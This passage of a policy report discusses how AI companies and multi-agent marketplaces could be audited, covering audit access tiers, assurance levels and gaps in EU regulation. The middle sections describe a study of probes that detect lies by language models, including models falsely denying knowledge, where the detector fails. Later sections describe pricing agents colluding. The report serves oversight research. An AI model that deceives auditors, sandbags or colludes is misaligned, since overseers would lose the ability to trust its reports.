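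METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions that both sides had agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. OpenAI agreed to the investigation without being legally required to, but it had a large say in what the public would learn about its own failure.

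### Promises and drafts in Washington

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Instead, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

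Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't specify which files the auditor may open or who receives the findings.

The SAFE AI Act would go much further, but it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The main advantage of government evaluators over auditors hired by the company is that they don't depend on it for their next contract. But the government would then hold more of the companies' secrets and need to protect them.

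The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, also proposes audits. Transformer reports that the bill's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, auditors may have little to check a company against except its own policies.

### Dividing a company's files among its auditors

Even an auditor with a broad mandate rarely needs every file. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how an AI developer could divide its files among internal auditors, who report to the company's board. They distinguish four types of information:

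| Type | Examples | What auditors can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | System documentation, test methods | Whether the safeguards are well designed |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, code | How the model and its safeguards behave |

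The proposed model has two tiers of auditors. Generalists can read governance documents, policies, and staff and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators can see the model's weights, the logs of simulated attacks and the evidence from security incidents, but only in a clean room, a closed computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The clean room can block copying and screen capture, and it records everything the evaluators do.

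Gomez and colleagues cite the US Federal Reserve as a precedent. Its rules on confidential supervisory information, such as examiners' reports on a bank, restrict access by role, purpose and sensitivity. The comparison supports dividing readers in this way, but it is imperfect because the Federal Reserve treats that information as its own property and decides who else may read it, whereas an AI developer would be deciding what its own auditors may read.

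Narrow access is sometimes enough. METR reviewed OpenAI's testing of its open model gpt-oss-120b by reading about the methods, without access to the weights. Apollo Research, a safety lab, looked for signs of scheming in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with limits on how long it had access and how much it could request. But documents alone can mislead. With the Boeing 737 MAX, proper procedures existed on paper, and only audits of daily practice showed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

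On the marketplace, a strict split between the tiers could hide a serious fault. If the generalists read a policy that sets the detection threshold at 4% and the technical evaluators read code that applies 6%, each document looks fine by itself. At least one auditor has to read both to catch the mismatch, and showing the policy to the technical evaluators would be safer than showing the code to everyone.

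### What four levels of audit can establish

People who rely on an audit also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At each higher level, auditors get more access and can draw stronger conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
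|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside the model, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
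| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and safety discussions | There were no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

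At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Neither level therefore offers much reassurance to a reader who suspects fraud.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that leading developers start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon move to AAL-2. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments. They estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These sums are small for a leading AI developer, but a small seller on a marketplace couldn't afford them.

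### How much access an audit needs

All these schemes are based on the assumption that auditors learn more when they have deeper access to a system. In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues tested this assumption on three audit tasks and measured the extent to which extra data or computing power could make up for less access.

For each task they trained a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor and answers one question from the information it receives. They varied the probe's level of access to the model, the number of queries or conversations it could use, and its size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence and then its hidden layers, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings.

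The first task, which used 1,650 small classifiers, was to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. In the second, which used 1,500 more, the probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| Task and measure | More access | More data | Larger probe |
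|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups (average error, lower is better) | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted answers (detection score) | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (detection score) | The first visible hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |

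The detection score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the third task, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. A company that refuses to show a model's internals could therefore make up for part of the lower score by providing more conversations, though in this task, on average, not all of it.

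The lie detector had learned from models that researchers had instructed to deceive, and it worked much less well on other kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On these, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. More data sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the detector adapted too closely to the lies it had seen.

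The first two tasks used tiny models trained on artificial data, and a better probe might achieve more with the same access. None of the tasks involved several agents. Still, the results suggest that a longer price history would probably help an auditor of the marketplace more than a look inside the sellers' models, because collusion is a pattern in prices, much as unequal treatment is a pattern in predictions. The task with substituted answers resembles the risk that the operator feeds its detector altered prices. In that task, a probe that saw only the answers did no better than chance, which suggests that the auditor would need to see further into the system, obtain the prices independently or rely on cryptographic evidence.

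### Who must disclose rules that several firms share

If the marketplace were in the EU, the AI Act would require almost no one to disclose its eight fields. The developers of the models behind the sellers' agents must give the AI Office documents about those models. Of these, the closest to a governance rule is the acceptable use policy, which covers how customers may use one developer's model. The required documents don't include the marketplace's thresholds, sanctions or cases.

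Each seller developed and uses its own pricing agent, so it is probably both a provider and a deployer of an AI system under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But pricing household goods is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the sellers won't have to keep logs under Article 12 even after December 2027.

The marketplace operator wrote the rules and holds the case log, but the Act may not apply to its detector. (The Act uses "operator" more broadly, for any provider, deployer, importer or distributor.) The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that counts price rises and compares them with fixed thresholds probably doesn't do that. A detector based on a language model would count as an AI system, but it might not be high-risk.

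Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's 2019 regulation on online marketplaces requires them to state in their terms the grounds on which they may suspend a seller. Sellers would therefore see much of the sanction ladder, but not the thresholds or the detector code. Where several firms negotiate common rules and nobody runs the environment, it is even less clear who should answer a regulator's request. The firms could solve this by naming one of them, or an outside body, to keep the master version of the rules.

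The Act covers linked agents better when they serve one high-risk purpose. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, discusses draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. If several components together influence a decision on credit, for example, the Commission would assess them as a single AI system, so a company couldn't escape the rules by splitting the work among agents. The guidelines don't cover separately controlled agents that share no such purpose, like those of the three sellers.

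Private audits share this limitation. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of assessing one part and drawing conclusions about the whole. They have in mind an auditor who tests a model and overlooks the company around it, but examining only one of the companies involved is the same mistake. Four separate AAL-4 audits could find that each seller and the operator follow their own policies, even though nobody has compared the sellers' instructions.

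### Whether any regulator sees the whole interaction

Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, concludes that when an incident involves several companies' agents, no single authority receives a full account. Each company reports only what appears in its own logs. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. This may bring some reports together, but it can't supply records that no company had to keep.

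Many harmful interactions would never produce a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Overcharging customers for saucepans probably doesn't fall into any of these categories.

An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and were unsure about 15–30% of the cases. Current models would probably do better, but the researchers had complete logs, which a regulator with one company's report lacks.

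Another of Nugteren's examples is a study in which two language models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when either worked alone. The study concerned adversaries who deliberately combine safe models, although the brief treats the result as a failure that arose purely from interaction. The result shows that testing models one at a time can miss a danger, but not how often ordinary agents cause harm by accident.

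Nugteren's conclusion also holds mainly for the AI Act. The brief suggests that competition law may suit cartel-like behaviour better. An EU competition authority can demand records from all three sellers and the operator, so in principle it can see the whole interaction. But it usually needs a reason to start an investigation, and it can obtain only the records that the companies kept. Until an investigation starts, only the operator sees the whole interaction, and it may earn a commission on every overpriced sale.

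The brief recommends giving agents verifiable identifiers, keeping logs that let investigators reconstruct an interaction, and setting minimum expectations for what companies share in a joint investigation. It also recommends pilot projects before binding standards. These steps would help, but the sellers shouldn't exchange logs with one another, because that would make collusion easier. It would be safer for each company to keep its own log, with common identifiers and synchronised clocks, and for only the authority or a bound auditor to combine the logs.

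Nugteren also wants users, researchers and civil society groups to be able to report suspected incidents, since patterns across companies are often easier to see from outside. California already accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But a customer who noticed three sellers raising their prices together would have to complain to a competition authority, because such a price rise isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53.
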